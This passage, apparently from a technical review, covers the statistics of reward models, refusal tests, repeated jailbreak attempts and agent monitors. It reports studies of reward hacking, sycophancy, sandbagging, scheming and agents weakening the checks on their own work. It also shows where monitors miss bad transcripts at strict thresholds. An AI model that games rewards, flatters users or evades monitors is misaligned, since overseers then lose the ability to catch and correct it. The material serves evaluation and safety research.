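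Even when ensemble members had different pretraining, they shared errors that training exploited. The share of assistant answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but not for responses far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

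A simple formula shows what more members can achieve. Suppose every member has the same bias $b$ and a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the random errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The expected squared error of the mean of $m$ members is

$$b^2+\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, averaging five members removes 40% of the variance, and no number of members can remove more than 50%. Averaging doesn't change the bias. Penalizing the standard deviation doesn't help either, because an error that all members share adds nothing to their spread. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble of unbiased reward models leads to the policy that the true reward would produce, while a growing ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that fits the biased average. Using different model families may not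 be enough to avoid a shared bias, since Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.26 across families.

### Testing whether confidence survives small changes

A developer can also check a reward model for weaknesses before using it in training. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how typos, irrelevant details, or a change of format or language affect the model's confidence in the better response. Confidence is the sigmoid of the score gap between the two responses. If a typo reduces the gap from 3.0 to 0.2, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55. An accuracy test would miss this drop because the better response still scores higher.

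For each pair $i$, the audit computes the drop $\Delta_i$ in confidence. The effect size is the mean drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, and the test statistic is the effect size times the square root of the number of pairs:

$$\hat e=\frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\text{sd}(\Delta)},\qquad \hat t=\hat e\sqrt{N}$$

If the perturbation has no systematic effect, drops and rises should be equally likely, so the audit randomly flips the signs of the $\Delta_i$ many times and checks how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. With 2,500 pairs, an effect size of only 0.05 gives $\hat t=2.5$, which is statistically significant but may not matter in practice. Zang and colleagues therefore fail a reward model only if the drop is both significant and larger than a margin the user sets. They test ten kinds of perturbation and correct for the extra false positives from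 running many tests.

The audit can detect fragile confidence but not stable errors. If a reward model gives the better response a probability of 0.05 both before and after a perturbation, the probability doesn't drop and the audit misses the error. The developer also chooses the perturbations in advance, whereas reinforcement learning can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test, such as the preference for lists.

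### Confidence and votes as training rewards

Developers can train a model on its own confidence or agreement, without a separate reward model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, use the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. They tested this on RewardMATH, where the task is to pick the one correct solution out of ten, so guessing would score 10%. Without any training for the task, Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows:

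| Signal | Correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer's tokens | 27.1% |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct | 16.6% |
| Written score | 13.3% |
| Perplexity of the whole solution | 2.1% |

Perplexity did far worse than guessing. Du and colleagues suggest that it includes the probabilities of many irrelevant tokens.

They then trained the model on pairs of its own solutions, which raised the first figure to 38.7% after two rounds. They used known answers to determine which solution in each pair was correct, and used confidence only to help select the pairs, favouring those with the largest difference in confidence between the correct and the incorrect solution. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier's confidence as a graded reward, but that verifier compares each response with a reference answer.

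Test-time reinforcement learning needs no known answers. The model samples a group of solutions $o_1,\dots,o_n$ to each problem, takes the most common answer $o^*$ as correct, and earns a reward of 1 for each solution that matches it:

$$o^*=\arg\max_o\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(o_i=o),\qquad r_i=\mathbf{1}(o_i=o^*)$$

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with training on internal confidence. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

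| Model | Before training | Confidence as reward | Majority vote as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 17.5% | 28.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.9% | 37.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | – | 26.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.6% | 52.1% | 58.2% |

Both rewards raised average accuracy for every model tested, and the majority vote raised it more. Wang and colleagues warn that the vote can also reinforce a popular wrong answer. Their method weights each vote by the model's confidence during its reasoning, and uses bootstrap resampling to find different target answers for different groups of solutions. This added another 1.8 to 4.4 points.

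### Why the signal stops working

Rewarding a model for matching the majority answer can raise its accuracy and still make agreement between its samples unusable as a confidence signal. The reward is highest when every sample gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Wang and colleagues' training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group average, so a problem stops affecting the model only when all the samples agree.

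Take 100 two-way questions. On 50 of them, agreement is 0.9 and the majority is right 90% of the time. On the other 50, agreement is 0.6 and the majority is right 60% of the time. Agreement is therefore perfectly calibrated. Now suppose training makes every sample match the original majority:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 67% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 75% | 75% |
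| Mean agreement | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| ECE of agreement | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A single sample becomes more accurate because the model now always gives the answer that used to win the vote. The majority's accuracy doesn't change, and agreement no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration could lower the confidence to 0.75, but it can't restore the ranking. The developer could still keep the original model and measure its agreement on each question to get the old signal.

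Real training also changes how a model answers other questions, so its accuracy can rise above that of the original model's majority vote. A fair test of whether training on votes teaches the model anything new would compare the trained model with that majority vote. The example also describes the end point of training, and votes on new questions may still vary enough to flag some errors. Accuracy gains like those in the maths tests can't show whether they do, because the gains would appear with or without a working confidence signal.

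Rewards that depend on correct labels don't have the same problem. Suppose a verdict is right with probability $q$ and the model reports confidence $p$. If the reward is simply $p$, the best report is always 1. If the reward is the negative Brier score, its expected value is

$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2,$$

and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(q-p)$, so the best report is $p=q$. The label is what makes an honest figure the best choice.

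Other successful uses of confidence as a reward also kept an outside measure of success. Kwok and colleagues added their verifier's score to the task reward. On a robotics task, the robot reached the same success rates in about 1.8 times fewer steps and finished at 76% instead of 69%. On maths, where they kept the reward for a correct answer, training was about 1.1 times faster. The verifier could still be wrong about intermediate steps, but a mistakenly high score would not earn the reward for finishing the task.

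### When consistency entrenches bad behaviour

Maths answers that a capable model repeats tend to be right, but undesirable behaviour can be just as consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven training methods that reward or enforce consistency. One method samples three responses and trains the model on the one with the highest average log probability. Another keeps only answers that match across different formats.

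| Behaviour introduced | Runs | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | 174 | 25% |

Consistency training thus usually reduced two of the behaviours but made sycophancy worse in most runs. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many unstable forms, while sycophancy is a stable habit of validation and praise. As evidence, they found that the training labels from an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The comparison is between two models, so it is only indirect evidence about how stable either behaviour is within one model.

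They also prove that selecting the highest-scoring of $k$ responses can't make bad responses rarer if $\eta(s)$, the probability that a response with score $s$ is bad, never falls as the score rises. If $\eta$ never rises, selection can't make bad responses more common. For example, if 40% of the higher-scoring half of responses are sycophantic and 20% of the lower-scoring half, a random response is sycophantic 30% of the time. The highest-scoring of three comes from the higher half with probability 7/8, so it is sycophantic 37.5% of the time.

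In most of their experiments, however, $\eta$ was nearly flat. In a test on reward hacking, training on a single response with no selection worked about as well as choosing from several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from training the model on its own outputs, whatever the selection rule. Sycophancy may be an exception. It fell by 0.7 percentage points on average when models trained on their own most probable responses without selection, but rose by 4.2 points when the method selected the most confident of three responses. Selecting responses with an outside reward model also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy, so the problem isn't specific to a model's agreement with itself.

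Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier work had found that two of the methods reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani's explanation is that those models usually gave good answers when the prompt contained no pressure to agree, and training spread those answers to other prompts, whereas in their own models it spread sycophantic answers.

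A safety judge trained to agree with itself would probably behave similarly. It would lose unstable errors but keep any bias that affects every run, such as a preference for longer answers. Africa and Mani didn't test judges, but they found that the average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so consistency may not be the cause. Developers should still retest refusals after consistency training.

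## Refusal tests: separating the model's randomness from the classifier's

A refusal test sends harmful requests to a model, and a classifier labels each reply as a refusal or an answer. The model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and the classifier may label the same reply differently on different runs. The classifier's token probability, or its agreement over repeated labels, measures confidence in the label of one reply, but not how the model would respond to the same request again.

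Suppose a model refuses a certain request 95% of the time. It refuses during the test, and the classifier labels the reply a refusal with 99% confidence. That confidence may be fully justified, but if people send the request 20 times, the model will answer at least once with probability

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

An operator who wants to measure the answer rate can collect more replies or label each reply several times. The law of total variance, used earlier to separate differences between reasoning traces from the final draw of the verdict, also applies here. *RAR^2* (2026), a paper on training rewards, uses it to split the variance of one label into differences between replies and the classifier's randomness on a single reply. If the operator averages $K$ labels for each of $n$ replies, the first part is divided by $n$ and the second by $nK$. Suppose a model answers 5% of the time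 and a classifier labels any reply correctly with probability 0.99 on each run. Differences between replies then contribute 0.046 to the variance of one label, and the classifier's randomness contributes 0.010. Unlimited relabelling would remove only the classifier's part, about 18% of the total, while doubling the number of replies would halve both parts. The average label would also be 5.9% instead of 5%, because the classifier labels 1% of the many refusals as answers. A majority vote over several labels would correct these random errors, but not consistent ones.

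Many tests can't separate the model's randomness from the classifier's. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), for example, compared 12 wordings of a judge's prompt, but it used one reply per request and ran the judge at temperature 0, so it measured neither kind of randomness.

### How risk grows with repeated requests

The 64% applies to a single request. For a whole test set, the average answer rate isn't enough to predict what happens after 20 attempts, as three ways of reaching an average of 5% show:

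| Answer rates across requests | Requests answered at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 64% |
| Varied, with many near zero | 44% |
| 100% for one request in 20, zero for the rest | 5% |

The middle row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over probabilities, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=9.5$. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this distribution to predict how often repeated jailbreak attempts succeed. If the success rate $\theta$ of each request follows it, the expected share of requests that resist all $N$ attempts is

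$$\mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^N]=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$ this share falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, so a small $\alpha$ means that extra attempts add risk slowly. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

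The ranking of attacks can also reverse with more attempts. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text of a request succeeded less often than another attack, but by the fifteenth they had succeeded more often. Feng and colleagues treat the attack, the reply and the label as one random trial, so some of these successes could be labelling errors.

All this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that shared server conditions can correlate the replies, which makes the usual error bars too narrow. Attempts within one conversation are not independent either. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents under continued pressure, Claude Opus 4.6 later completed the unsafe task in 8% of the cases it had first refused, and Mistral Large 3 did so in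 60%.

### How often refusals change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this variation in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks, with no jailbreaks. It replied to each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies across the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five labels at one temperature were not all the same.

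| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Labels changed even at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that when a server groups requests differently, it adds numbers in a different order, and a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then the rest of the reply. In that study, only 12% to 58% of temperature-0 replies were identical between runs, and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal labels changed. The changes nearly cancelled out in the averages, so a benchmark score can be fairly stable even when the results for individual requests vary.

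Many of the flips in Larsen's study involved partial compliance. Over all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of requests received more than one label, but this fell to 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal. Llama's labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for self-harm requests. The variation for copyrighted text may reflect the model's uncertainty about whether reproducing it is harmful.

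Larsen also tested how well a few runs predict the majority label from all 20, using Llama's replies and a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. One run matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the majority label from five runs, one run matched it 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per request, and more at high temperatures or for deployment decisions.

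Three samples may be enough to find the most common label, but they are too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs. The majority label also hides failures, since a request that the model refuses on 12 runs and answers on 8 still counts as refused. If the model answers 5% of the time, three runs will all be refusals with probability $0.95^3\approx 0.86$. Three refusals in a row rule out only answer rates above 63%, by the bound for rare verdicts given earlier.

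The same problem affects Larsen's estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need. The median was two expected attempts, but it covers only the 454 of 3,504 model-request combinations in which at least one of the 20 replies complied. Requests with answer rates well below 5% would mostly have shown no compliance and been excluded.

### How much of the instability comes from the judge

Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Larsen detected these by looking at requests where a model gave exactly the same reply five times, since any difference in the labels must then come from the judge. Llama gave five identical replies to 643 requests, and the Claude judge gave mixed labels for only one of them. Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the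 mixed labels.

At least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore labelling noise. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen2.5's replies, it would have given mixed labels for about 51 of the 876 requests even if the replies had never changed. This extrapolation is rough, because replies that repeat exactly may be easier or harder to label than others, but it suggests that the judge could account for a large part of the 9.2% in the table.

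Relabelling replies with the same judge can't show whether two judges apply different standards. On the roughly 35,000 replies from Llama and Qwen2.5 that both judges labelled, the Llama judge found compliance in 5.6% and the Claude judge in 8.3%. They agreed on 89.1% of labels, mostly because both labelled the great majority of replies as refusals.

### Thousands of samples and the errors they collect

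In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured rare failures directly by sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1.0, again without jailbreaks. They labelled the replies with StrongREJECT, a classifier trained to score how harmful a reply is.

| Model | Harmful reply at temperature 0 | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
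|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures probably overstate the failures, because false alarms accumulate too. If a model always refuses and the classifier wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, 10,000 samples will include at least one flagged reply 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) used a crude classifier that counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Repeated sampling raised the success rate to 100%, although some of the replies were incoherent.

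StrongREJECT is a better classifier, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt it in this role. In that study, people rated replies that StrongREJECT had flagged at nearly the same threshold, and judged only 1,437 of 6,642 (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but its remark that the lowest harm ratings were the most common fits the counts.) Most of these replies came from jailbreak attacks, so the rate for plain requests could differ.

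If 22% of flagged replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a single flagged reply has a 0.22 probability of being a real failure, and ten flagged replies have a 0.92 probability of including at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. In the test by Angell and colleagues, the least certain failures are the requests that took thousands of samples to produce one flagged reply.

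Even an evaluator built for this purpose can distort the measured rates. The one in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag 38.8% of replies from a model that gives hazardous replies 2% of the time, and 42.5% from a model that does so 10% of the time. The benchmark therefore grades models relative to a fixed reference system and warns against reading the absolute rates as precise.

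Angell and colleagues also reduce the number of samples needed, by combining resampling with token probabilities. They alter the model's internal activations so that it complies more often, sample $k$ replies $x_i$ from this altered model, and weight each harmful reply by how probable it was under the original:

$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

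where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the altered model is 200 times as likely to write counts as 1/200 of a failure. The method, called importance sampling, matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It needs access to the model's weights, and labelling errors still affect the result.

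A precise rate for one wording may not apply to another. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it rose to 0.19 with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

### Reading the refusal rate from the model's own probabilities

Refusals often start with a stock phrase, so an operator with access to the tested model's logits can try to estimate its refusal rate from the probability of that phrase, without sampling. This probability is separate from the classifier's confidence in its label. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that Llama 3.2 3B begins its reply with "I can't". About 88% of refusals began with that phrase, and its probability separated refused from answered requests with an AUROC of 0.764. The model's randomness may explain part of the gap from a perfect AUROC of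 1, because each request had only one labelled reply, and a model that refuses a request 60% of the time will sometimes answer it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did the reverse and computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but misses the same information in other words. Repeated sampling comes closer to the quantity of interest and costs far more. If request $i$ produces harmful output with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful output over $n$ requests is

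$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which gives the 64% from the earlier example when every $p_i$ is 0.05 and $n$ is 20.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model, also called ProbGuard, to predict from a model's token probabilities how often its resampled replies would be labelled unsafe. The researchers let a model write the first few tokens of a reply, then sampled 16 continuations at temperature 1.0. A classifier labelled each finished reply, and the share labelled unsafe was the harm rate for that opening. The researchers trained the guard to predict this rate from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities.

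They compared this input with a token-based input and with the model's hidden states (its internal activations), using the same sampled harm rates as the training target. The guards trained on Qwen3-8B, and the test used the first ten tokens of replies to prompts from the PKU safety dataset. The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between the predicted and sampled rates, so it isn't comparable with Brier scores for individual verdicts.

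| Input to the guard | Qwen3-8B, Brier / ECE | Llama 3 8B, Brier / ECE | Gemma 2 9B, Brier / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 0.0159 / 0.0179 | 0.0286 / 0.0409 | 0.0055 / 0.0058 |
| Hidden states | 0.0886 / 0.0290 | – | – |
| Output distribution | 0.0141 / 0.0249 | 0.0227 / 0.0275 | 0.0043 / 0.0070 |

The output distribution had the best Brier score for all three models, but the token-based input had a lower ECE for two of them. The hidden-state version did not transfer to other models. Most of ProbGuard's advantage over existing guards seems to come from its training target. On Qwen3-8B, the best existing guard had a Brier score of 0.1151. Training on sampled harm rates with the token-based input lowered it to 0.0159, accounting for 98% of the total improvement, and the full distribution contributed the rest.

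Using only sixteen continuations also makes the target noisy. The estimates typically differed from those based on 128 continuations by 0.071, and 3.6% of safe/unsafe decisions changed. Squaring 0.071 gives about 0.005, so roughly a third of the 0.0141 may be sampling noise that no guard could predict.

The labelling classifier is a more serious limitation. In a separate test, it flagged 5.8% of safe replies and 94.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, a true harm rate of 5% would appear as about 10%, and the guard would learn that inflated rate. The calibration test uses the same classifier, so it can't reveal this bias. ProbGuard's estimate also depends on how the reply has begun. After "I cannot", the harm rate may be near zero, even if the model answers the same request on other runs.

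### Token probability or repeated labels for the classifier

No published study appears to directly compare a classifier's token probability with repeated labelling of the same refusals. For a classifier that answers with one token, the binomial relation still applies, so repeated labels only estimate the token probability. For a classifier that reasons first, it is an open question which signal better identifies mislabelled refusals. Larsen's check on identical replies measured repeated labelling but not token probability.

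The closest evidence comes from panels of different classifiers. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the majority vote of three classifiers matched that of three human annotators on 45 of 50 replies. The classifiers had split on three of the five errors, so sending split votes to a person would have caught only those three. The human annotators had split on all five. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that human annotators disagreed about replies that stated a limitation and then offered partial help. This disagreement reflects an unclear definition of refusal, and more labels from the same classifier won't resolve it.

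Classifiers can also agree on a wrong label. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges labelled 100 replies, chosen to include many difficult ones. They agreed on 89, and a human reader disagreed with 8 of those labels. In seven of the eight, the judges had called an answer a refusal, which would make the model look safer than it is. The errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were in the opposite direction, partly because people rated only flagged replies. For some types of request in that study, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

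The choice of classifier can matter more than its randomness. On AILuminate, another MLCommons safety benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed 43.8% of the variance in safety ratings to differences between judges and 16.7% to judges differing on particular items. Rating fewer items with more judges reduced the standard error by 9% for the same budget.

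## Agent monitors: rare events and very low false-alarm rates

An agent monitor is a model that reads the transcript of an AI agent's work, including its tool calls and their results, and returns a suspicion score. A person reviews transcripts that score above a threshold. Serious misbehaviour by agents is rare, whereas half the items in a moderation benchmark like Hu's are harmful, so a monitor needs a much stricter threshold.

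### What rare events demand of a threshold

Suppose agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day and ten of them are bad. The table shows what reviewers would receive if the monitor caught eight of the ten at every threshold. This assumption is generous, because stricter thresholds usually catch fewer.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
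| 1% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 44% |

A useful threshold is therefore far out in the tail of benign transcripts' scores. Average calibration gives almost no information about that tail, since a monitor that never flags anything and always reports 99.99% confidence has an ECE of zero on these transcripts.

How rare bad transcripts are depends on what counts as bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work. If 1.9% of sessions are bad, most alarms would be real even with a 1% false-alarm rate. But false alarms at that rate would also account for about half of a measured 1.9%, so it matters that the researchers had a second model argue against every severe flag.

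*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of transcripts over five months, and none at the highest level. That is less than one moderate alert per 10,000 transcripts, far below the 1% to 20% false-alarm rates at which most published tests measure detection.

A monitor can have a high AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, and still miss many bad cases at a strict threshold. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the best prompted monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts. *From Probe Scores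 to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that also read the agent's internal activations. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of bad cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms and 74% at the threshold set for 10%, below the 80% the researchers had required at both.

### Too few levels

If a monitor answers yes or no and the operator runs it five times, each transcript gets between 0 and 5 flags. Suppose 2% of benign transcripts get all five. Requiring five flags then produces 2,000 false alarms a day, and the only stricter threshold flags nothing. The operator can reach a 1% false-alarm rate by reviewing a random half of the unanimously flagged transcripts, but this also discards half of the bad ones. Pairwise judges with three levels of agreement had the same problem at a 10% error limit, and it gets worse as the limit tightens.

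More runs give the agreement score more possible values, but they don't necessarily separate the highest-scoring transcripts. If each run flags a benign transcript with probability 0.999, all twenty runs will still flag it 98% of the time.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, compared repeated yes-or-no verdicts with graded scores. Their monitors looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend, in synthetic transcripts. They measured partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates up to 20%, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one 0.1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor, the results were:

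| Monitor output | Runs | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.269 |
| Yes or no, averaged | 5 | 0.495 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.905 |

Asking for a graded score thus helped far more than repeating the question and used a fifth of the compute. A scale from 1 to 100 did about as well as one from 1 to 10, and the researchers note that models tend to use only multiples of 5 on the 1-to-100 scale.

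Part of the gap comes from where the threshold between "yes" and "no" fell. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of scheming transcripts and 30% of benign ones. Its ordinary AUROC is 0.80, but an operator who wants fewer than 30% false alarms can only discard flags at random, so its partial AUROC is 0.30. A prompt that made the monitor more reluctant to answer "yes" might have scored much better. The comparison also omits token probability, which might have beaten the five votes with a single run if the monitor answered without reasoning. Storf and colleagues report suppressing the monitor's reasoning for this test, but the instructions they print ask for a written analysis before the answer, so it is unclear whether the monitor reasoned first.

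A score from 1 to 10 can also be too coarse for very low false-alarm rates. If 1% of benign transcripts receive a 10, flagging only the 10s still gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, so no threshold on a single score can achieve 0.1%. Averaging five scores gives 46 possible values instead of 10. Storf and colleagues found that rerunning the monitor at temperature 1 added little variance compared with the choice of test transcripts, but they don't report whether averaging improves detection at strict thresholds.

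*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of coarse scores at a 1% false-alarm rate. It studied text moderation and the detection of unsupported answers, not agents, but its thresholds are closer to what agent monitors need. The table shows the share of unsafe texts that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught across nine moderation tests.

| Signal | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
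|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Verbalized confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, verbalized confidence caught no unsafe texts on five of the nine tests. On one of those five, token probability caught 94.9% of them. The two signals ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so Chegini and colleagues attribute the failure to the model using only a few distinct confidence values. If more than 1% of safe texts receive the highest value, any threshold that flags texts at all will exceed a 1% false-alarm rate.

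Token probability caught fewer unsafe texts after the model reasoned, which pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1 even when the verdict is wrong. In one example, the probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. For a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for moderation, reasoning raised accuracy but reduced the share of unsafe texts caught at 1% false alarms from 40.0% to 13.8%. An operator who picks a monitor by its accuracy could therefore choose the one that catches fewer unsafe texts at the threshold in use. Telling QwQ to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain recovered some of the loss, raising the share caught after reasoning on one test from 21.5% to 40.1%.

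### Probabilities pinned at 0 or 1

A token probability can take far more values than a vote count, but it is useful in the tail only if those values differ in practice. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tests verifiers, which are models that check whether the earlier conversation supports a statement before an agent stores it in long-term memory. Liu and Zhao read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the 100 most probable tokens. With Gemma 4 31B, one of the two words was so improbable that 84% to 99% of scores were tied at the lowest value this list could show.

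They then recovered the exact probabilities for 153 verdicts, 120 from Gemma and 33 from a Qwen3 model. The median probability of the losing verdict was about one in ten billion, and the highest was about four in a billion. The exact values changed one Qwen decision and no Gemma decisions. The audit sampled verdicts at the limit of the list, so the median doesn't describe every verdict, though nearly all Gemma verdicts were at that limit.

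Liu and Zhao concluded that the near-binary scores of Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B couldn't support a tuned threshold, so they accepted whichever verdict was more probable. Qwen's scores were more graded, but nearly all of them were on the "yes" side. At the default cut, Qwen admitted 96% to 99% of unsupported memories. The researchers could move its cut, and did so, with these results on 313 supported and 78 unsupported memories:

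| Verifier and evidence | Unsupported memories caught | Supported memories rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tuned cut, cited passages only | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen, tuned cut, more history and detailed checks | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma, default cut, cited passages only | 33% | 16% |
| Gemma, default cut, more history and detailed checks | 41% | 6% |

With the fuller evidence, Gemma caught more unsupported memories than Qwen and wrongly rejected fewer supported ones. A verifier with pinned probabilities can therefore be the better classifier, but the operator has to accept its false-alarm rate. In the example above, a monitor with a fixed 6% false-alarm rate would raise about 6,000 false alarms a day. The study tests how adjustable the scores are, but it doesn't test how well they find rare events, because about a fifth of these memories were unsupported.

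Log-odds solve part of this problem. A losing verdict with probability $10^{-9}$ and one with probability $10^{-10}$ both leave the winner with a probability that rounds to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Their log-odds are still easy to tell apart:

$$\ln\frac{1-10^{-9}}{10^{-9}}\approx 20.7,\qquad \ln\frac{1-10^{-10}}{10^{-10}}\approx 23.0.$$

Log-odds rank verdicts in the same order as exact probabilities, so they only restore differences that rounding removed. If benign and bad transcripts are mixed between 20.7 and 23.0, a cut at 22 separates them no better than chance. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because it keeps the order of the scores.

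Log-odds also require the probability of the losing verdict, which many APIs leave out when it is this small. The log-odds vary between runs, too. When Liu and Zhao repeated their scoring, Qwen's log-odds typically changed by 0.2 to 0.5, while those of Gemma and Llama barely changed. A transcript whose log-odds are that close to the threshold could be flagged on one run and passed on the next. Averaging the log-odds over several runs would reduce this noise.

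### Repeated runs and mixed panels

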